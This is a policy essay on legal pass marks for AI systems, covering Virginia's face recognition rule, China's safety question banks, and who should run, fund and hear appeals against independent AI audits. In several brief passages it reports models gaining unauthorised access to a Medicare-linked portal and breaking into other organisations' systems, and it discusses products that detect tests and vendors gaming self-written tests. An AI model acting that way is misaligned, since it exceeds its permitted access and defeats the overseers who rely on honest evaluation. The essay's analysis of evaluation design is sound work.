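The heading of the directive's list of approved algorithms includes the notation "R=1, T=0". In NIST's one-to-many results, this means that only the top candidate counts and that the threshold is zero, so the software always returns a candidate, however weak the resemblance. If police run 1,000 searches with software that has exactly 98% true positives, and 600 of the people they are looking for are in the database, the top candidate will be the right person in 588 searches and the wrong person in 412.

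| | Person is in the database (600 searches) | Person is not in the database (400 searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Top candidate is the right person | 588 | 0 |
| Top candidate is the wrong person | 12 | 400 |

The software puts the wrong person at the top of the list in 412 of the 1,000 searches and still meets the pass mark. NIST has good reason to use this setting, since it simulates an investigator who looks through the candidates and rejects the poor ones. The setting measures how well a search finds someone who is in the database, but it can't measure how often a search points police towards an innocent person.

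The one-to-one route doesn't test searching at all, which is a different weakness. An algorithm could therefore qualify for police searches mainly on comparisons made for border control. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, comparing one photograph with 1.6 million pictures of other people would produce 1.6 false matches on average.

Legislators could have avoided both problems by also limiting false positives. For example, a rule might require 98% true positives at a threshold where no more than 1 in 100 searches for people outside the database returns a candidate. Vendors could then no longer pass by loosening the threshold.

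### Choosing the datasets

The phrase "one or more datasets" allowed vendors to qualify on their best result. NIST's one-to-many datasets include profile mugshots and lower-quality webcam photos, according to ID Tech Wire. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for legislators, reports that the best algorithm makes seven times as many errors on webcam-quality images as on good ones. At that ratio, software that misses 0.5% of people in good photographs would miss 3.5% in poor ones. It would pass with 99.5% on the good photographs and fail with 96.5% on the poor ones, which are closer to stills from a shop's security camera.

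The 2025 directive made this kind of selection harder. Neurotechnology, another vendor, counted six one-to-one scenarios in NIST's results in October 2026, so a vendor that needs five can leave out only one. But on the one-to-many route, the directive doesn't specify which three datasets count, so a vendor can leave out the ones with the worst images.

The demographic condition was even vaguer. Neither the statute nor the directive defines "minimal" or specifies which kind of error to compare. Software could have the same true positive rate for Black and white people, missing 1% of each group, but falsely match Black people ten times as often, which would put them at greater risk of wrongful arrest. Legislators had figures to work with, because NIST published measurements of demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms in December 2019, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*.

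Even official summaries made the rule sound stricter than it was. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, describes the requirement as 98% true positives "across all demographic groups". That rule would have been clearer than the enacted text, because software that reached 99% overall but 95% for one group would have failed.

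### Approved versions and automatic updates

The directive approves at least 15 specific versions of algorithms from ten developers, including Clearview AI, Idemia, Innovatrics and Corsight AI. A police force can ask the state to review a product that isn't on the list, unless state security policy already bars the vendor. The pass mark therefore left buyers with plenty of choice, though nobody has published how many vendors applied and failed, or decided not to apply.

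Police also had to confirm with the vendor that they were using the approved version, which could be difficult. The State Police's system ran algorithms from Rank One Computing, and their annual reports list version RankOne-014 for 2022 and RankOne-015 for 2024. The software updated itself during routine maintenance, so a force could switch from an approved algorithm to an untested one without anyone deciding to.

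The statute names NIST's "Face Recognition Vendor Test", but NIST later renamed the programme and split it in two. This caused no problems because the procedures for submitting software stayed the same. If NIST had redesigned or closed the test, police and vendors might have had to ask a court or the legislature which test the law required.

### Almost no recorded use

Legislators asked for a review of how police used face recognition, including how accurate it was for different demographic groups. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) had nothing to review because no police department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024.

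The department then surveyed 199 local and campus police forces, and 154 gave usable answers. Of those, 151 said they had not used the technology, either directly or through another agency or a commercial service, and three said they had. Two had withheld their data to protect current investigations, as the law allowed, and the third didn't know it had to report.

The Virginia State Police owned a facial recognition system but reported no use of it from 2022 to 2024, and discontinued it in March 2024. The department's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* records no searches and no replacement product.

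Lack of money was the most common reason for not using face recognition. Of the 132 forces that had never considered it, 67 said they couldn't afford it, 57 had never thought about it, and 37 lacked the staff; forces could give more than one reason. Eight answers cited difficulty with the state's model policy or its reporting rules. The survey didn't list the accuracy requirement as a possible reason, so it can't show whether the pass mark kept anyone out. The pass mark probably had little effect, since approved products were on sale.

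Nationally, about 10% of police departments use face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists, compared with 2% of those that answered Virginia's survey. The difference could come from the earlier ban, the paperwork, the many small forces in the survey or a combination of these. Because face recognition was used so little, the Department of Criminal Justice Services declined to make recommendations. Nobody measured whether approved software produced fewer wrong matches than other software, or whether the rule prevented any wrongful arrests.

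### The pass mark expires

The 2022 act, including its pass mark, expired on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *§ 23.1-815.1. Facial recognition technology* has gone back to the 2021 ban for campus police, who may not buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) had removed the same wording from the section on local police, so the expiry should have restored the ban for them too.

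The 2021 ban never covered the State Police. The 2022 act created a new section for them, and that section's expiry appears to have left them with neither a ban nor a required test. If legislators wanted the State Police to use only accurate software, this is the worst possible outcome.

### From the laboratory to the street

The Policing Project distinguishes three kinds of test, and NIST's evaluation is only the first.

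| Kind of test | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The algorithm alone, on stored images | NIST's evaluation |
| Scenario | The whole system, in a staged version of its use | Volunteers in masks at a mock border check |
| Operational | The system in real use, with its own images, settings and staff | Police trials on public streets |

Scenario tests can reveal problems with a particular use before anyone deploys the product. In 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored one on travellers wearing face masks. On average, errors on masked faces were more common for people with darker skin, and vendors learned of the disparity before it affected passengers.

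A British test of police cameras shows how a pass mark like Virginia's could do harm. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested live face recognition cameras used by police in London and South Wales. Volunteers whose photographs were on a watchlist walked past the cameras among ordinary pedestrians. At one of the standard threshold settings, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers and raised a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by when the watchlist held 10,000 people.

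That system would have failed a 98% pass mark. The police could have raised the figure by loosening the threshold, but at looser settings the false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people. A law that set a minimum for true positives and no maximum for false alerts would have rewarded the change. (Virginia barred real-time tracking, so the comparison concerns the wording of the rule and not whether such cameras would have been legal there.)

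Operational tests also measure what people do with the software's results. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six earlier trials in London and published their report in 2019. The cameras produced 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as implausible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost 4 in the crowd. Even after this review, only 8 of the 22 people they stopped were on the watchlist. Current software is much better, but a test of stored photographs can't measure how well officers judge an alert.

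Police forces more often publish counts of successes. The Federation of American Scientists cites 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in New York's first five years of use, and 100 arrests in London with fixed cameras. Neither count gives an error rate without the number of searches and wrong matches.

The federation also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit, after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. A high score on NIST's test would not have made that picture usable. Virginia's ban on citing a match to obtain a warrant addresses this kind of case more directly than its pass mark did, because police must find other evidence first.

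For these reasons, the Policing Project wants legislators to make NIST's test a minimum that vendors must meet and to require operational testing too. It acknowledges that there is no agreed procedure for operational tests. The evidence on sepsis alarms and street cameras supports the same combination of a common test and local validation.

### China's question banks

China's pass rates appear in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets safety requirements for generative AI services, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 risks and specifies three banks of test questions.

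| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The standard calls for two checks of the 90% rate, one by people and one by software such as keyword filters or classifiers, each on at least 1,000 questions. It also calls for people to check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, and at least 96% of those items must be free of illegal or harmful material.

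The second and third banks correct the mistake in Virginia's rule. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the first bank, because it would produce no risky content, and on the second, but it would fail the third. The third bank must also include questions about sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid them.

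To keep assessments current, the standard also requires providers to reassess a model after an important update. They must update the question banks at least once a month and a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords at least once a week. No legislature could revise a test that quickly. But the standard doesn't specify how many questions must change, so a provider could apparently comply by replacing a handful.

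### Companies that write their own questions

In Virginia, every vendor took NIST's test, but China has a pass mark without a common test. Each Chinese provider builds its own question banks, tests its own model and marks the answers. The standard sets the size of the banks and the minimum number of questions for each risk, but contains no shared questions. If two companies both report 93%, one may have written easier questions, so customers can't use the results to compare products.

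Self-testing also makes the test easy to game. The standard recommends building a bank of risk questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. It doesn't require the final test to use different questions. Several companies whose products are subject to these rules, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the standard, along with universities and government institutes.

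The question banks have to cover every language a service supports and every kind of content it generates, including images, audio and video. A multimodal model that reads a photograph and replies in writing generates only text, so its provider could apparently meet this requirement without including any images in the test.

### How a recommended standard becomes binding

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. The legal obligation comes from a separate regulation, the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which requires a company whose public service could influence public opinion to carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to its text, the standard supports this filing process. A company that ignores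 the standard would have to persuade officials in some other way that its service is safe.

This resembles the EU's use of harmonised standards, but the Chinese process gives officials more control because they examine a service before the public can use it and don't rely only on companies' own tests. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were questioning models directly, and that one company failed its first review without a clear explanation and took months to pass.

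The process has not closed the market. From February 2024, companies preparing to file could follow an earlier, similar technical document on which the new standard is based. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. This total excludes services that failed, gave up or never applied, so it doesn't measure how much competition the rules prevented.

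Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text from the Standardization Administration of China, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

### Two risks out of 31

The Chinese test mainly covers content safety. Eight of its 31 risks are political or social, such as inciting people to subvert state power or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals.

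Only the last two risks, grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user, concern capability. They apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those that provide medical or financial information. The main bank must have at least 20 questions on each, so as few as 40 of its 2,000 questions could test capability. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 20 of them. A financial service that got all 20 wrong and everything else right would score 98%, above the 90% it needs.

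The standard also requires providers to use "technical measures" to make answers more accurate, but sets no pass rate for accuracy. A product could meet every numerical requirement and still misread half the pay stubs a bank gave it. China's rules are therefore a precedent for requiring companies to meet numerical targets before launch, but not for a legal test of whether a model can do a particular job.

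Their effect on safety is also unknown. No public study appears to compare how often Chinese services produced harmful content before and after the standard, or to test whether services with higher pass rates receive fewer complaints. Comparing the months before and after November 2025 would not settle the question, because companies had already been working to nearly the same requirements for more than a year.

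## Who would set, run and pay for the tests

Virginia's legislature set a pass mark and relied on NIST for the testing, while China lets companies write their own test questions and mark the answers. A government that required a test for loan software or street cameras could assign the testing to a public laboratory, a standards body, licensed private auditors, or an industry or academic consortium. The table shows how the work would probably be divided under each option.

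| | Public laboratory | Standards body | Licensed private auditors | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the questions | Laboratory staff | Usually nobody, since the committee writes only the method | The auditor, or the owner of a certification scheme | Member companies or universities |
| Runs the test | The laboratory | The vendor or an outside assessor | The auditor | The consortium or its members |
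| Pays | Taxpayers, perhaps with fees from vendors | Committee members' employers for the drafting, vendors for the testing | The vendor | Members and donors |
| Changes the pass mark | The legislature or a regulator | The committee | The scheme's owner, unless a regulator sets it | The members, unless a regulator has to approve |
| Hears appeals | A regulator, then a court | The authority that applies the standard, then a court | The audit firm, then whoever licensed it | An internal panel, then perhaps a public agency |

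### A public laboratory

NIST runs its face recognition test itself but doesn't set a pass mark. Virginia set its own at 98%, and a vendor that thought this was too strict had to take it up with the state's legislators, because NIST couldn't change it. This separation protects the testers from a lot of lobbying.

A public laboratory still depends on the government for money. One of the founders of NIST's AI safety programme writes in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that more than 200 organisations joined its consortium, but its small evaluation team lacked both the funding and the access to work alongside the leading AI companies.

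A government testing body can also come under political pressure. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that staff at the NIST centre that reviews advanced models had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the administration's framework for these reviews keeps the criteria and the evaluators secret, so outsiders can't check the results. National security may justify some of this secrecy, but it would be hard to justify when testing models that read pay stubs. NIST's face recognition programme keeps its images private but publishes its methods and scores.

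A small country could draw on international guidance when working out its methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators, based on the work of public bodies in nine countries and the EU.

### A standards body

CEN and CENELEC write Europe's harmonised standards but don't test products. Their committees could specify how a tester should photograph documents, count errors and report them, but somebody else would have to take the photographs and run the software. Employers usually pay for their experts' time on a committee, so a large vendor can afford a seat more easily than a credit union can.

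Changing a pass mark written into a standard would take another round of drafting and voting. A standards body is therefore better suited to writing the reporting rules, which change slowly, than to maintaining secret questions that a tester has to replace every year.

### Licensed private auditors

Schellman, an American cybersecurity assessment firm, already sells accredited AI audits, meaning that an outside body has checked its competence as an auditor. Accreditation is the closest existing equivalent to a licence for this work. In a related scheme, the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC have combined SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents. The scheme includes quarterly retesting, according to Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*.

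Private auditors can add staff faster than a government laboratory, but the vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, so it can shop around for a pass. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of passing a test it should fail. If the vendor hires five auditors who each use different questions, the chance that at least one passes the model is about 34%, even if all five are honest. Vendors should therefore have to register every audit before it starts, and the regulator should publish all the results.

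CIO Dive reports that California is planning a framework to help businesses find outside assessors. Many businesses already have their AI systems audited voluntarily, so a licensing scheme would build on an existing market.

### A consortium

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors to measure dangerous capabilities and check safeguards. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessments are. The report describes good practice but does not give anyone the power to fail a product.

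A stronger industry body may follow. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body similar to FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also describes such a body as possible and predicts that its success will depend on the details of its design.

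FINRA's appeals process would be worth copying. A broker that loses before a FINRA panel can appeal within the organisation, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and finally to a federal court. If AI developers couldn't appeal to a public body, established AI companies could fail a new competitor's product and also decide its appeal.

Buyers could form a consortium instead. The insurers that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pay for injuries, so they benefit from accurate crash ratings. A group of lenders would have a similar interest in accurate tests of document readers. It could supply realistic documents and pay a university to run the test. Credit unions would need seats on the committee that chooses the questions, to keep large banks from controlling it.

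### The European taskforce proposal

Two years before the EU gained its current powers to test models, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a group of vetted, independent researchers to write and update standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. The paper was a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The standards would promote four qualities:

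- Internal validity means that a result is correct for the conditions of the test and doesn't come from a flawed method, such as too few questions.
- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability means that other organisations can run the test on their own equipment without much extra engineering.

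Letting more laboratories run a test can make it harder to keep the questions secret. If ten laboratories can run a test of loan software, all ten have the secret questions, and any of them could leak them. A regulator could reduce the risk by sharing the test program and practice questions widely but keeping the scored questions in one place.

Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes quickly. They suggested placing the taskforce within the AI Act's scientific panel, which helps develop evaluation methods, or its advisory forum, where CEN has a permanent seat. The taskforce would have set rules for evaluators, but other organisations would still have had to run the tests.

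The EU has since strengthened its powers to test models, though it has not created this taskforce. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) took effect on 10 August 2026 and sets out how the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to a model through the interface that customers use or, if the evaluation requires it, access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it. This access can extend to everything the company's own employees can see.

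The Commission can also make a company stop logging the evaluators' activity, which would help keep secret questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation might have been willing to test Claude Fable 5 if it had been given a similar guarantee.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run evaluations. Before doing so, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, probably by necessity, because many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, and the Commission can cancel an appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

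The Commission also expects to have a third-party assessment capability in 2027 to support its AI Office. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026) notes that the Commission hasn't said which models it will assess or which benchmarks it will use.

### New audit duties in the United States and Australia

Illinois will require independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the law, SB 315, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to hire their own auditors, as in financial auditing, and publish a summary of each audit, though not the full report.

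At the federal level, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. Six companies have agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Avani Desai, whose firm would gain from stricter qualifications for auditors, points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

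Australia has announced requirements for AI audits but not yet enacted them. The Prime Minister of Australia's release *AI in Australia's interests* promises a set of Australian Standards for AI. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that new legislation would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly, and that a new regulator would enforce the rules (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). The plan followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

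The timetable for legislation is uncertain. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) expected it to reach Parliament in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported in November that the government had set no date. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* makes a new AI Safety Institute responsible for testing emerging capabilities and advising existing regulators, so public and private testers may both have a role.

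Nearly all of these rules address severe risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. None requires tests of how well a multimodal model reads a bank's loan files or detects someone collapsing in street camera footage. A developer could pass an Illinois audit with a model that misreads one pay stub in five. Many vendors of loan and camera software would also fall outside these rules, because they build on other companies' models or use small ones.

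The new rules could still help indirectly, by producing trained evaluators and defining what counts as independence. A regulator for loan software could then adopt the same conflict-of-interest rules and hire some of the evaluators.

### Whether auditors can be independent

People who favour outside testing often cite the failures of self-assessment. The European think tank interface compares self-assessment to letting companies write and grade their own exams, and says that the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. The EU's AI Act does not require this consistently, since providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

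An outside assessor still has a conflict of interest if it depends on the company's fees. Many AI assessors are small organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations are not independent at all, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof from AI companies to critics, who end up having to show that a model is dangerous.

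An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, is good evidence that how auditors are paid matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

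The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat checks. But a regulator could copy the whole package for loan software by assigning each vendor an auditor, paying the auditors from a common fund, and having a second auditor retest a random sample of products.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund assessors. The federation objects that AI safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no auditor depends on a single funder. This is a weaker safeguard than random assignment, because an auditor with ten funders from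 the same industry may still hesitate to upset them.

### Access and useful results

Evaluators disagree with companies, and sometimes with each other, about how much access evaluators need. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants them to have the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it is one of four organisations that OpenAI agreed to embed in November 2026. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

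Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that AI companies themselves reported several recent incidents in which research models broke into other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what had happened.

A test of loan software needs much less access. The tester has to run the product that customers buy, with its prompts and tools, but doesn't need to inspect the model's weights or attend the developer's meetings. Demanding full access for every product that reads documents would raise costs and security risks without making the measured error rate more accurate. Deeper access would be worthwhile if the tester suspected that the product could detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

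Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses what evaluators can do with their access and how to make the results useful. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), writing about a Brookings workshop in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, report that many existing methods are poorly suited to systems that act on their own over time and interact with users. An auditor who could inspect every part of TD's mortgage agent might still learn little by asking it one question at a time.

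The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, is more worried about badly designed audits. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that an audit system could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Employers can largely decide whether their software falls under the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

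The companion article in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but stresses that even good assessors struggle to build tests that measure what they intend. This fits the evidence on multimodal benchmarks, where models can score well without seeing the images.

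The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, puts more trust in companies' expertise. In its report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support the approach of California's frontier AI law, under which developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and public bodies check their claims. They argue that this produces evidence for later rules without fixing today's methods in law. They also say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the public checks would mean little. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of experts is.

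The choice between these views depends on how hard the work is to check. Outsiders may struggle to test for a danger that only a developer's own researchers understand. But any experienced credit reviewer can tell whether software copied the right income from a pay stub, so a lending regulator has less reason to let vendors design the test. The regulator also needs to list the products the law covers, to avoid New York's mistake.

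### What the tests would cost

Little public information exists on what AI audits cost. Running an existing agent benchmark costs hundreds or a few thousand dollars per model, but a regulator would also have to pay for writing questions, photographing documents, checking logs and hearing appeals. Those tasks would probably make up most of its budget.

As an illustration, if this fixed work cost $3 million a year and testing each product cost another $5,000, testing 100 products would cost $3.5 million, or $35,000 per product. With 20 products, the cost per product would rise to $155,000. A test for a small market, such as software that detects falls, would therefore need public money or a fee that few small vendors could afford.

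A levy on sales would spread the cost more fairly than a flat fee. If the 100 products had combined sales of $1 billion, a levy of 0.35% would cover the $3.5 million. A vendor with $2 million in sales would pay $7,000 instead of $35,000, and one with $200 million would pay $700,000. The tester would also get the money whether or not a vendor liked the results.

The levy has drawbacks too. Vendors would pass some of it on to lenders and towns, and the largest vendors might expect more influence because they paid the most. Collecting the money through the tax authority and publishing the tester's budget would make that influence harder to use. For street cameras, which are mostly bought by public bodies, paying for the test directly from taxes may be simpler.

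### Appealing against a secret test

A vendor that fails a legally required test may lose its market, so it needs a fair chance to show that the tester made a mistake. But if every vendor that fails can see the questions, the test won't stay secret for long. Testers also need to keep their own work private from the companies they test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without this privacy, it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results.

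The EU's new rules offer a possible solution, although they were written for cases where developers of general-purpose models face fines. A company has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. It can see redacted versions of the documents behind those findings. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full versions, sometimes only at the Commission's offices. They may not work for the company or show it what they have seen. If they join the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission.

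A regulator of loan software could adapt this procedure:

1. Every vendor receives its error rates by type of question, document and image quality. It can then learn that its product fails on photographs with glare without seeing the photographs.
2. A vendor that fails can appoint an outside expert, who inspects the questions, the reference answers and the product's responses in a secure room.
3. The expert can challenge individual reference answers or the way the tester ran the product.
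4. A panel that includes neither the question writers nor any competitor decides each challenge.
5. If the panel finds an error, the tester corrects the scores of every product that took the test and retires the question.

Correcting only the challenged questions would favour the vendor, because it has no reason to report mistakes that helped it. Suppose the pass mark is 72% and a product gets 714 of 1,000 questions right, or 71.4%. The vendor's expert successfully challenges 12 questions. The product's answers to 8 of them were correct but had been marked wrong, and the tester removes the other 4 because they were impossible to answer. The score becomes 722 out of 996, or 72.5%, and the product passes.

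But the tester should also check the questions that the product was marked as getting right. If 5 of those reference answers were also wrong, and the product had matched them, its score would fall to 717 out of 996, or 71.99%, just below the pass mark. Checking the full answer key after any successful appeal costs more, but otherwise a vendor could gain points by hiring a more persistent expert.

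When a corrected score is this close to the pass mark, the best response is one longer retest with fresh questions. The vendor could pay for the retest and get the money back if the product passes. The regulator would have to limit each product to one such retest, or vendors could use appeals to get extra attempts.

A court should be able to review the panel's decision, with a closed session for the secret questions. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts. A testing regulator should not have that option for a question that decides whether a product passes. If it can't show a question even to a trusted expert, it should leave it out of the score.

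Appeals would matter less if the law required only a published score, because the tester could mark a disputed result as under review and lenders could keep buying the product. If the law set a pass mark, the regulator would also have to decide whether the vendor could keep selling during the appeal. It could let products already in use stay on the market for a short period if staff checked every answer, and make new products wait until the appeal was decided.
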